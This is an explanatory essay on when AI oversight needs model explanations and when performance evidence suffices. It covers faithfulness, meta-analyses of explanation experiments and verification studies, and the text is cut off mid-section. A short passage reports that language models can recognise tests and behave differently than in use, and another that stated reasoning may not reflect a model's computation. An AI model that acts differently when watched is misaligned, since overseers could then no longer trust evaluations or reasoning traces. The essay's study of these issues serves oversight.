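# When AI oversight needs model explanations and when performance evidence is enough

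## What explanations and performance evidence can each show

Human oversight of an AI system means that people watch what the system does and step in when something goes wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a deliberate activity meant to reduce the risks of using the system for a particular task. Overseers can draw on two kinds of evidence. An explanation gives the person judging a model information about why it produced an output or how it works in general. Performance evidence consists of results measured on test cases, in trials or in use, without reference to how the system works inside.

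Suppose a hospital wants a program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, hours before a doctor would notice it. One program caught 90 of every 100 cases in the records of three other hospitals, but nobody, including its makers, can explain why it flags one patient and not another. A competing eight-item score, which a nurse can add up on paper, caught 80 of every 100 with about as many false alarms. The hospital's safety officer has to decide whether ten more cases caught in every hundred justify using an alarm that nobody can explain. That decision depends a good deal on what the hospital's staff would do with an explanation.

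### Kinds of explanation

The vocabulary of interpretability is unsettled. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) argued that "interpretability" had no agreed meaning, even though conference papers used it as if it were a mathematical term. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) defined it broadly as the ability to explain or present something "in understandable terms to a human".

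The eight-item score is an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to read its actual rules or weights. The survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) also covers decision trees, which are sequences of yes-or-no questions, and additive models, which sum a separate contribution from each input. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argued for building such models from the start, because explaining an opaque model afterwards is likely to "perpetuate bad practices".

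Nobody can read the more accurate sepsis program in this way, so a separate method would have to supply a post hoc explanation. A feature attribution gives each input a number for how much it contributed to the output. For example, it might show how much a patient's blood pressure raised the predicted risk and that age lowered it slightly. Some attribution methods get these numbers by fitting a simple model that imitates the complicated one on similar cases. For an image, the attribution is usually a heat map, or saliency map, which colours the parts that most influenced the output. A counterfactual describes a change to the input that would have changed the output, such as a lower heart rate that would have prevented the alarm. Explanation by similar examples shows earlier patients whom the model treats as similar to the present one, and the reader judges how alike they are.

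Language models allow two more kinds of explanation. A model can write out reasoning along with its answer, often as a step-by-step "chain of thought", and researchers can examine its internal activity or weights. Evidence from inside the model is called white-box evidence, while behavioural evidence is performance evidence that comes from a language model's outputs alone. Stated reasoning doesn't fit neatly into either category. It is an output like any other, so readers need a reason to treat it as a report on the model's computation.

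*Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, presents a white-box method. One copy of a language model turns a snapshot of internal activity, a long list of numbers, into a few lines of English. A second copy tries to rebuild the numbers from the English alone, and training rewards the pair for a close match.

### Faithfulness

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it accurately describes what the model computed. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They imagine a system that explains its answers by highlighting parts of a text. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would soon do better with this system than without it, because they could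 recognize wrong answers by the highlighted punctuation. But the highlighting is unrelated to how the model reached its answers. An experiment in which explanations improve people's decisions can therefore show that the explanations are useful without showing that they are faithful. People also cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because they would need to know already how the model works, and then they would not need the explanation.

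Explanations have to be tested another way, usually by changing something and watching the result. To test a heat map, researchers erase the parts of the input that it marks as important and see whether the output changes. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) turns this idea into a definition, which requires that relevance scores predict the effects of a stated family of changes to within a stated tolerance, and that the model's training included changes of that kind. Jacovi and Goldberg would hold interpretable models to the same standard. They point to attention weights, the internal numbers a language model uses to weigh one word against another. Researchers had treated these weights as inherently readable until later work cast doubt on that.

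White-box methods let researchers intervene more directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked a Claude model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Their analysis suggested that a component representing Texas became active as the model worked out the answer, Austin. When they replaced that component with one for California, the model answered Sacramento. If the explanation had been wrong, the swap probably would not have produced that answer.

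Šekrst and Geld use this case to criticise the autoencoders. If a second model can rebuild an activation from a text, the text identifies the activation, as a label identifies a box, but it may still misdescribe what the activation does. The developers, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), acknowledge in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that training does not explicitly reward faithful explanations, and they back their case studies with independent methods. Anthropic reports that the texts sometimes invent details of the conversation, and its researchers look for recurring themes in them instead of trusting single statements.

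For stated reasoning the evidence is mixed. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on similar cases. They gave other language models, acting as predictors, a question and a model's answer to it, and asked how that model would answer a slightly different question, first without its explanation and then with it. Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

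gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 9 points out of a possible 30, or 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. But between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one dilemma about a car, GPT-5.2 chose to drive straight on and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it chose to swerve, which again killed the men.

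*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* takes a stricter view, that chain of thought fails the paper's definition because nothing ensures that the text reflects the computation. The two findings are compatible if faithfulness comes in degrees, as Jacovi and Goldberg proposed. Stated reasoning carries real information about a model, but an overseer who relies on it for a single serious decision will sometimes be badly misled. Stated reasoning may also be getting less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

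Even a perfectly faithful explanation has a limit, because it describes the model and the overseer often wants to know about the world. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, show this with a formula from elementary statistics. Let university performance depend on a test score X₁ with weight β₁ and on quality of schooling X₂ with weight β₂. A linear model that leaves schooling out will give the test score the weight

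b₁ = β₁ + β₂ · Cov(X₁, X₂) / Var(X₁)

where the fraction measures how closely schooling moves with test scores. If β₁ is 2, β₂ is 3 and the fraction is 0.5, the model's weight is 3.5. Anyone can read that number. Nobody can see from it that 1.5 of the 3.5 reflects schooling, and an admissions officer who takes the whole of it for the applicant's ability has misread a fully transparent model.

### Performance evidence from the test set to daily use

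The easiest performance evidence to get is accuracy on a test set. Developers hold back part of their data, run the trained model on it and count the errors. A high score shows that the model has found a pattern that holds in those data. But if the pattern comes only from how one hospital keeps its records, a random split puts it in both the training and test data, and the score stays high. The labels may also fail to measure what they are meant to measure. Mukundan and colleagues mention health spending, which is a poor measure of health need where people have unequal access to care.

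Testing on data from other places can reveal part of the first problem, distribution shift, which is a difference between the cases in a system's tests and the cases it handles in use. But this testing doesn't measure how well people do when they use the system. In a study that Mukundan and colleagues describe, 1,298 participants worked through medical scenarios. Those who had a language model's help identified the relevant conditions less accurately than those who used their ordinary resources, although the models had done well alone.

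A prospective trial follows the system on new cases as they arrive, with the staff who will use it. If investigators randomly assign patients to care with or without the system, they can attribute a difference in average outcomes to its use. They can do this without knowing how the system works, which is why some writers compare opaque AI to drugs that doctors prescribe without understanding their mechanism. The result applies only to the outcomes the trial measured and the arrangement it tested. If a trial shows that AI-written summaries save doctors time, someone still has to measure whether the summaries preserve the clinical meaning. If clinicians caught the system's mistakes during the trial, the benefit it found does not justify using the system without them.

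Monitoring in use adds results from patients, equipment and habits that did not exist when the trial ended. But when a nurse acts on a sepsis alarm and early treatment stops the illness, the record shows an alarm with no sepsis after it, so a successful alarm looks like a false one.

Language models can recognise that they are being tested, whether or not they say so, which is called evaluation awareness. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, good test results may not carry over to ordinary use.

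### The four oversight tasks

The hospital might want an explanation when the safety officer buys the system, and again later. Oversight has four tasks: approving a system for use, checking individual outputs, finding the cause of a fault, and answering to a person affected. These tasks overlap with the layers of oversight that Gaube and colleagues distinguish, in which one person corrects outputs in real time, another watches for longer-term trends and retrains the system, and a third enforces legal and contractual duties.

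Approval concerns the system as a whole, so a good trial in a similar hospital might be enough without any explanation. A nurse checking a single alarm needs evidence about that alarm. When it sounds for a patient who looks well, the nurse knows that most alarms are right, but that share is the same for every alarm and gives no reason to doubt this one in particular. An explanation might give such a reason, as might a reliable confidence estimate or an examination of the patient.

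The nurse's role in the process also matters. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish a human "gate", who must act before the process yields a decision, from a human "switch", who can stop or change a process that otherwise runs by itself. If the program pages a doctor only after the nurse confirms the alarm, the nurse is a gate and has to judge every alarm. If it pages the doctor automatically and the nurse can cancel, the nurse is a switch and mainly needs a sign of when to look.

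Suppose false alarms double on one ward. Performance evidence shows the fault, and breaking the figures down by shift or by monitor may narrow down the possible causes. The figures may still not show what in the model responds to the change. Lindsey cites this kind of work as one reason Anthropic invests in white-box methods, since investigations of unwanted behaviour often depend on finding what drove the model's decision.

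Finally, a family asks why no alarm sounded for their father, which the program's average accuracy cannot explain. Mukundan and colleagues argue that people need to be able to challenge the assumptions behind a conclusion about them as well as the data that went into it. To do that, people need reasons, but not always a readable model. Kim and Doshi-Velez's *Machine Learning Techniques for Accountability* lists interpretable models as one of several approaches, alongside openness about data and process and later inspection of outputs.

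### Doshi-Velez and Kim's rule

Doshi-Velez and Kim argued that a system needs no explanation if unacceptable results have no significant consequences, or if people have studied the problem well enough, and validated the system in real applications, to trust it even though it is imperfect. They observed that many systems do without explanation, including ad servers, postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance, which all compute their outputs with no human intervention. A badly chosen advertisement meets the first condition. Collision avoidance can only meet the second, so high stakes alone do not create a need for explanation.

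Explanations are needed when the formulation of the problem is incomplete, meaning that something people care about is missing from the goal or the tests. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish this incompleteness from uncertainty. Engineers can quantify the uncertainty in an estimate of a missile's position and reason with it, but incompleteness produces a bias of unknown size.

"Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning" describes five situations in which the specification of a problem is incomplete. Scientists seeking knowledge cannot state in advance what would count as knowledge. Engineers cannot list every circumstance in which a complex system might fail. A lender may want a fair model but have a notion of fairness too abstract to encode, or may overlook a bias that nobody thought of. A system may optimise a stand-in for the real goal, as when a clinical program optimises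 cholesterol control without accounting for whether patients will keep to the treatment. Two well-defined goals, such as privacy and accuracy, may conflict in ways that people can only settle case by case. In all five situations, an explanation is one way to show the effects of what the specification leaves out.

The rule focuses on the right question but leaves much undecided. Its safety argument for requiring explanations could also apply to systems covered by its second exemption. Nobody can test a collision avoidance system on every possible input either, so someone must decide how much validation is enough, and the rule sets no threshold. The rule also classifies whole problems, but an overseer has to consider each task within a problem. The sepsis program might be validated well enough to approve and still leave the family without an answer. Doshi-Velez and Kim hypothesize that explanation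 needs vary with whether a person wants the general pattern or the reason for one decision, how severe the gap is, how much time there is and how expert the person is, but they leave these hypotheses for experiments to test.

Explanations cannot fill every gap in the evidence. Mukundan and colleagues give the example of an epidemic in which a thousand recorded infections could mean two thousand real ones, with half detected, or ten thousand, with a tenth detected. In their notation, p(o) is the distribution of everything observed, and q(z | o) is any assumption about how a hidden quantity z relates to it. The product p(o) · q(z | o) fits the observations equally well for any q. Full disclosure of a model's computation would show which assumption it makes, but finding out whether that assumption is true takes new evidence or an argument from knowledge of the subject.

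### Accepting and rejecting an AI's output

When a person checks single outputs, there are four possible results.

| | Person accepts the output | Person rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **AI is wrong** | Overreliance | Error caught |

Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion without weighing other information, is one cause of overreliance. Overreliance can also occur without it, as when a nurse weighs all the available information and still accepts a false alarm.

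Checking a system's outputs is hard, and a person who does it may make no more correct decisions than one who accepts everything. If 80 of 100 outputs are right, accepting them all gives 80 correct decisions. Rejecting 20, of which 10 are wrong and 10 are right, also gives 80. Rejections help only when more of them fall on wrong outputs than on right ones, and an explanation helps only if it raises the ratio of wrong to right outputs among those rejected. An explanation that only makes the system look more trustworthy leads people to accept more outputs, both right and wrong, so underreliance falls and overreliance rises.

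The most demanding aim is human–AI synergy, in which person and system together do better than either alone. Gaube and colleagues place it above two more modest aims, taking over when the system fails and catching its errors. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists ways automation can undermine all three aims when people make the final decision: they may rely on it too much, lose track of the situation or lose their skills. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI in drug development, treats human review as a control that must itself be tested directly, because workload, missing information or a badly placed approval step can weaken it. Any explanation that a hospital adds to help the reviewer also needs direct testing, since adding explanations to AI advice has brought only a small benefit on average in experiments.

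## Average effect of explanations in experiments with AI advice

Most experiments on explanations follow the same design. Researchers collect cases whose answers they know, such as hotel reviews that are either genuine or fake, and assign participants at random to three groups. One group classifies the cases alone. Another also sees an AI's answer to each case, and a third sees the same answers with explanations. If the people with explanations get more cases right than the people who saw only the AI's answers, the explanations helped.

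*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) used this design for two tasks, guessing people's income from census data and predicting whether defendants would reoffend. The explanations were short decision rules. The AI's predictions tended to make people more accurate, but the researchers detected no further improvement from adding the rules. Participants followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong, whether or not they saw the rules.

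Other experiments have come out differently, so researchers pool them in meta-analyses. To put scores from different tasks on one scale, they divide the difference between two groups by the spread of individual scores:

standardized mean difference = (mean of group A − mean of group B) / standard deviation

The standard deviation is roughly how far a typical participant's score lies from the average. Suppose people with unexplained AI advice get 70% of cases right on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If explanations raise the average to 75%, the standardized mean difference is 0.5. By convention, 0.2 counts as a small effect, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

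### Explained advice against unexplained advice

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 studies of explainable AI (XAI) from 27 articles. The tasks included spotting poisonous mushrooms and offensive tweets, choosing insulin doses and predicting whether borrowers would repay. Haag left out studies in which the same person tried several kinds of support, because practice in one round could raise scores in the next.

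People given AI advice with explanations outperformed people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76, about 4,600 participants). They outperformed people given AI advice without explanations by only 0.09 standard deviations (0.01 to 0.16, about 7,700 participants), so most of the benefit comes from the AI's answer. On a 100-question test where scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, these differences are about five more correct answers and about one more, respectively.

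Even the small average gain from explanations is doubtful. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, checking for faults such as unclear randomisation, participants dropped after the fact and selective reporting. The gain was 0.05 (not statistically significant) in studies at low risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in the four at high risk. Without those four, the overall estimate falls to 0.07 and its interval (−0.01 to 0.15) includes zero. These intervals are also narrow enough to make a large average benefit unlikely.

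The type of explanation made no significant difference. Compared with unexplained advice, the effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Only the effect for attributions differs significantly from zero, but the intervals for the other two are wide, so there is no good reason in these data to prefer one type. Haag suggests that the effect depends on how well an explanation's form fits the task. For instance, a counterfactual may be more useful to someone exploring how a system behaves than to someone sorting cases quickly. The meta-analysis did not measure fit, so this remains a hypothesis.

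An earlier, smaller meta-analysis had a similar result. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) found that AI with explanations improved people's performance, but no more than the AI's predictions did alone.

### People with AI against the better of the two

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, applied the more demanding standard of human–AI synergy. They collected experiments that reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone and people with the AI, and compared the combined performance with the better of the other two.

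The search found 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, with 370 effect sizes. On average, people working with AI scored 0.64 above people alone, but 0.23 below the people or the AI alone, whichever did better (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

That average combines two opposite results. In tasks where people alone beat the AI, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.46. In tasks where the AI alone beat people, people with AI fell 0.54 short of the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study, both with the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy.

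| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Accepting every AI answer would have given a score of 73% on the hotel reviews. Participants scored 69%, so in every hundred reviews they overruled four more right answers than wrong ones. In the bird task, participants' changes corrected 17 more answers per hundred than they made wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. If so, an explanation in the hotel task would have had to give participants knowledge they lacked, and highlighting a few words in a review may not do that.

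Explanations made no significant difference to average synergy, which was −0.25 where participants saw them and −0.21 where they did not, according to the supplement to the preprint by Vaccaro and colleagues. Showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference either. Vaccaro and colleagues advise researchers to put less effort into explanations and more into dividing the work between people and AI. In one experiment they describe, a model classified the images for which its estimated accuracy was higher than a person's, and people classified the rest. Together they reached 84% accuracy, against 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. But only three of the 106 experiments divided the work in advance, and in one of them, on summarising text, people did better alone.

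Haag's small gain and Vaccaro's loss are compatible because they are measured against different baselines. Suppose people alone get 60% of cases right and the AI alone gets 80%. People who see the AI's answers get 72%, and people who also see explanations get 74%. People with explained advice then score two points higher than people with unexplained advice and 14 points higher than people working alone, but six points lower than the AI.

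The right baseline depends on what the overseer can choose. If a hospital's rules require a nurse to confirm every sepsis alarm, the hospital should compare nurses who see explanations with nurses who don't. If the program could page a doctor by itself, the hospital also has to ask whether adding the nurse's check improves the results. Haag's comparison is better evidence on the effect of explanations themselves because its groups did the same task, while Vaccaro's figures for explained and unexplained advice come largely from different experiments with different tasks.

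### Explanations with and without feedback

Participants in most of these experiments never found out whether they had been right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind Vaccaro's analysis and found only 10 in which researchers told participants the correct answer, usually after every case. They then estimated synergy separately for experiments with and without this feedback. The estimates for advice without explanations come from the supplement to their preprint.

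| Average synergy | No outcome feedback | Outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| **AI advice with explanations** | −0.31 | +0.30 |
| **AI advice without explanations** | −0.14 | −0.02 |

People who received AI advice with explanations but no feedback did clearly worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. When they received both explanations and feedback, they seemed to do better than either the person or the AI alone. Feedback without explanations made little difference.

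A plausible reason for this pattern is that an explanation can contain signs that an answer is wrong, but people have to learn what those signs are. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights punctuation whenever its answer is wrong. The highlighting would help only people who found out which answers were wrong. A participant who sees the AI's answer, its explanation and then the correct answer thirty times has a chance to notice such signs.

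The evidence that explanations increase synergy when people get feedback is thin, though. The +0.30 average rests on 24 effect sizes, against 148 for explanations without feedback, and its 95% credible interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true average could be zero or slightly negative. None of the studies varied feedback by design, and the experiments with feedback may have differed from the others in ways that also raised synergy, such as easier tasks or more useful explanations. Berger and colleagues added each characteristic that Vaccaro had recorded to their model, and the direction of the results held, but this can't correct for unrecorded differences. They wrote in the preprint that explanations increase synergy "only" when people can learn from feedback, but changed "only" to "mainly" in the published paper.

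The paper by Alufaisan and colleagues is one of the ten with feedback. Participants received it in the task on reoffending, yet explanations still added no benefit beyond the AI's predictions. One experiment can miss a real effect, so feedback may still help people benefit from explanations, but this result shows that it doesn't guarantee a benefit. A proper test would randomly assign participants to the four combinations in the table and compare the groups on the same cases.

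The existing studies may also understate learning, because most report only an average over all cases, which mixes a participant's first attempts with the last ones. Berger and colleagues obtained case-by-case data for three studies and found that participants came to follow a better-performing AI over time if they had informative signals to learn from.

If feedback turns out to matter, it will be hard to provide in many of the jobs where people want explanations. Berger and colleagues note that late or noisy feedback hinders learning. Nurses would learn little from sepsis alarms, because a patient who is treated in time may stay well, just as after a false alarm. A lender sees which borrowers default but never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. An employer could train staff on old cases with known outcomes, though none of these experiments tested whether the effects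 of such training last.

### Effects that cancel out in an average

Explanations can change which errors people make without changing their average accuracy. Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases. Without explanations, people accept 70 of its right answers and 15 of its 20 wrong ones, so they decide 75 cases correctly. With explanations, they accept 75 right answers and all 20 wrong ones, so they still decide 75 correctly. A meta-analysis of accuracy would record no effect, even though people no longer catch any of the AI's errors.

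Some studies in Haag's collection show shifts of this kind. In one, participants judged hotel reviews with an AI's help. Highlighting the words that counted against the AI's answer, as well as those in favour, reduced overreliance but did not significantly change overall accuracy. In another, participants decided on loans with advice from a biased model. Explanations generally improved their performance but also brought their decisions closer to the model's biases, which an overseer who looked only at accuracy would have missed.

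Explanations can also help in one task and harm in another. They improved people's judgements about mushrooms, but in an investment game about loan repayment they sometimes led people to follow wrong predictions. Still, such contrasts seem to be the exception in Haag's data. In the comparison with unexplained advice, chance didn't account for about half of the variation between results. When Haag removed the five most unusual of the 68 results, that share fell to 15%, while the average rose only from 0.09 to 0.10. Most of the studies therefore found similarly small effects, and the average isn't simply the result of large gains and losses offsetting each other.

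*The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reanalysed data from 242 participants who judged loan or job applications with AI advice. All of them saw the AI's confidence and either a local explanation (a feature attribution for that applicant) or a summary of the model's rules or general behaviour. When the AI was right, high confidence nearly tripled the odds that the participant was right too, while a local explanation raised them by about half. Confidence also takes much less time to read. But being right in these cases meant agreeing with the AI, so the figures measure what makes people agree, not whether they can tell good advice from bad.

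In a separate analysis of cases where the AI was wrong and reported low confidence, Cau and Spano found that the effect of local explanations depended on "need for cognition", a personality trait defined as how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. With local explanations, participants who scored low on this trait copied the AI's errors less often, while those who scored high copied them more often, perhaps because they reasoned their way to a justification for the wrong answer. The finding rests on 133 decisions and is barely statistically significant (p = 0.041), so it is too weak to justify assigning explanations to staff by personality. It is still evidence against the assumption that careful thinkers are safe from a persuasive explanation.

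### Laboratory tasks and professional oversight

Conditions in these experiments differ a good deal from those in a hospital ward or a bank. Berger and colleagues coded the conditions behind all 370 effect sizes in Vaccaro's collection and found that all came from artificial settings in which participants had only one task. The median participant judged 30 cases, nearly always in one session. Researchers paid participants for good performance in 141 of the 370 conditions and offered no such payment in many of the others. A nurse, by contrast, responds to sepsis alarms alongside other duties for months or years, and a mistake can be fatal.

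It is unclear whether these differences make explanations more or less useful to professionals. Professionals know more about their cases than online participants do, so they might notice when an explanation cites something irrelevant, but they also have less time to read it. The limited evidence on expertise is not encouraging. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference in synergy between experts and non-experts. One article in Haag's collection reports that explanations did not consistently improve accuracy in two studies of neurological diagnosis, one with members of the public and one with medical participants. In a separate experiment, heat maps did not protect hospital clinicians from a deliberately biased model.

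Errors are also far more common in many experiments than in a system that a hospital would buy. Cau and Spano's loan task used a model that was right on 83% of its test cases, but the researchers chose cases so that half of the advice participants saw was wrong. This gives more data on how people respond to errors, but participants also learn within a few cases that the AI needs watching. A nurse who has confirmed fifty correct alarms in a row has much less reason to read the next explanation closely.

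Laboratory measures of accuracy usually weight all mistakes equally, but in practice a missed case of sepsis is much worse than a false alarm. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that human review may be worthwhile even when it lowers average accuracy, if reviewers prevent rare and very harmful errors. The same could be true of explanations, but few of these experiments were designed to test this. Studies in health care have not filled the gap. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 140 studies, found that most of them reported benefits when clinicians worked with AI, but they usually measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes.

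For these reasons, a figure of 0.09 or 0.05 is a poor forecast for any particular workplace and is more useful as a starting assumption. Anyone who proposes explanations as a safeguard because they will help staff catch more of a system's errors should have evidence from the task in question, since the average experiment has not produced that result. Such evidence exists for some tasks. In experiments with mazes, for example, explanations that made the AI's answer easier to check reduced overreliance.

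The averages also cover only one of the four oversight tasks, checking individual outputs. Haag excluded studies in which participants tried to predict what a model would do, and did not consider explanations that developers use to diagnose faults in their models. No participant had to decide whether to approve a system, find out why it had begun to fail or answer a person it had harmed. An explanation that doesn't improve a nurse's accuracy could still show an engineer that the program responds to the brand of a monitor instead of the patient's condition.

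## Mazes and formal proofs, where the answer can be checked

In many early experiments on explanations, the AI was far more accurate than the participants. Participants therefore scored higher if anything made them agree with it more, even if they couldn't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Bansal, Wu and colleagues removed the AI's advantage in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) by choosing cases on which it was about as accurate as people working alone.

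Their participants decided whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). Some worked alone. Others saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and the rest also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI, or phrases that a researcher had picked. For the LSAT, a researcher wrote a short argument for each possible answer, including the wrong ones.

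On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and people who also saw the AI's highlighted words reached 88%. People and AI together therefore did better than either alone, but the explanations made no significant difference in this task or the other two, even though participants learned after each case whether they had been right, the kind of feedback Berger and colleagues think people need.

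The confidence figure was already a good guide to errors. The AI misjudged 8 of the 50 reviews in each set, and 7 of those 8 were among the 25 on which it was least confident. Participants could have examined nearly every mistake by giving extra care to only those 25.

Explanations of the AI's answers also changed which cases people got right, even though the averages were similar. In the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explanations made participants more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Bansal and colleagues illustrate how this can happen with a review that opens with praise and ends with criticism. If the AI highlights the praise, a reader may stop there. In the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could classify those reviews correctly without help, so participants may have noticed obvious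 mistakes and learned to rely on the AI less.

The researchers also tried highlighting the evidence against the AI's answer when the AI's confidence was low. Participants then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. Doubting an answer only helps people who can find out whether it is wrong, and to do that on an LSAT question, they have to work through it.

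### The effort of checking a maze

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, studied when people make that effort. They asked participants which of a maze's four possible exits was the true one. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had managed alone in pilot studies. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route passed through a wall.

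The mazes had grids of 10 × 10, 25 × 25 or 50 × 50 squares. Highlighted routes made no detectable difference to overreliance in the small and medium mazes. In the large mazes, they reduced overreliance and, in an exploratory analysis, also raised accuracy. A small maze is so easy to solve that a highlighted route saves almost no effort, but in a large maze, checking whether the route crosses a wall is much quicker than searching for the exit.

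The form of the explanation also mattered. Some participants received the route as a list of moves ("left, left, up, right"), which contains the same information as a highlighted line but takes much longer to follow. They accepted wrong suggestions more often than people with highlighted routes, and about as often as people with no explanation. In another version, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people shown this version accepted a wrong suggestion, though that is a very small group.

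Money had an effect too. When a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of 1 cent, participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is partly a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to lose. In a simplified version of their account, checking is worthwhile when

p · B > c

where p is the chance that the AI is wrong, B is what a person loses by accepting a wrong answer, and c is the cost of the check. (This assumes that a check always reveals an error and that the person can then correct it.) If the AI is wrong 20% of the time and a correct answer earns 50 cents, a check is worth up to 10 cents of effort. If a correct answer earns 1 cent, it is worth a fifth of a cent.

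This account could explain why so many earlier experiments found no benefit. Reading an AI's justification for its answer to a reading comprehension question takes about as much effort as reading the passage. By the same formula, if the AI is wrong only 1% of the time, a check is worth half a cent even at the higher rate of pay. Few people would keep checking for that amount unless an error costs far more or the check takes almost no effort.

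The maze results come from favourable conditions, because the researchers made sure that every wrong answer had a visible flaw in its explanation. The highlighted route was also an unusual kind of explanation, because the researchers had simulated the AI and there was no computation for the route to describe. The route helped because it was evidence about the maze.

### Fok and Weld's argument about verification

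Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, turned this observation into a general theory. They argue that an explanation improves a person's decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. For this purpose, it largely doesn't matter whether the explanation is faithful to the model. They compare mazes to a class of problems in computer science whose solutions may take extremely long to find but are quick to check. One example is colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. Anyone can check a proposed colouring by looking at each connection once.

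To support the theory, they sorted 29 tasks from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people check the AI's answer and whether people and the AI together did better than either alone.

| Result for people with AI and explanations | Explanation lets people verify the answer | Explanation does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Better than either alone** | 5 | 0 |
| **Better than either alone, with or without explanations** | 0 | 3 |
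| **Not better than either alone** | 0 | 21 |

The five successes involved a trivia quiz, a set of questions with answers in Wikipedia, the mazes, and two sets of multiple-choice questions. Most of the failures used feature attributions, which don't show whether the model's answer is right.

Unlike a maze solution or a formal proof, a prediction that a defendant will reoffend can't be checked when it is made. Suppose an AI makes this prediction and explains that it does so for everybody under 25 with three or more earlier arrests. A judge can confirm the age and the arrests from the file, and an engineer can confirm that the model follows the rule, but neither learns whether this defendant will reoffend, because the outcome is still in the future. This theory is consistent with the experiment by Alufaisan and colleagues, in which the short rules didn't help.

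The table is weaker evidence than it looks because Fok and Weld classified experiments whose results they already knew, and whether an explanation "enables verification" is partly a matter of judgement. They describe verifiability as a spectrum. The maze results are better evidence because the researchers varied the effort of checking and assigned participants to the different versions. But they show that an answer can be verifiable in principle without any benefit, since a written route allows the same check as a highlighted one.

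"Only" is also too strong. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system, which highlights punctuation whenever it is wrong, would help users reject bad answers without letting them verify anything. A real explanation might do the same, for instance by showing that a model relied on something obviously irrelevant. A more cautious claim is that explanations help people judge single outputs when they make errors easier to detect, and that checking the answer directly is the most dependable way to detect them.

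Even a good check may be able to confirm an answer but not rule it out. A person can confirm that an exit is right by seeing that the highlighted route reaches it without crossing a wall. If the route does cross a wall, the exit may still be right, so the person has to solve the maze to find out.

### Making people think before they see the advice

If people skip checks to save effort, a designer can try to make skipping harder. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this by showing 199 online participants photographs of meals and asking them to replace each meal's highest-carbohydrate ingredient with one that was low in carbohydrates and similar in flavour. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested four replacements, showing the carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity for each.

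Some participants saw this advice immediately. Others had to click a button to see it, make their own decision before they saw it, or wait 30 seconds for it to appear. The researchers call these three designs cognitive forcing functions.

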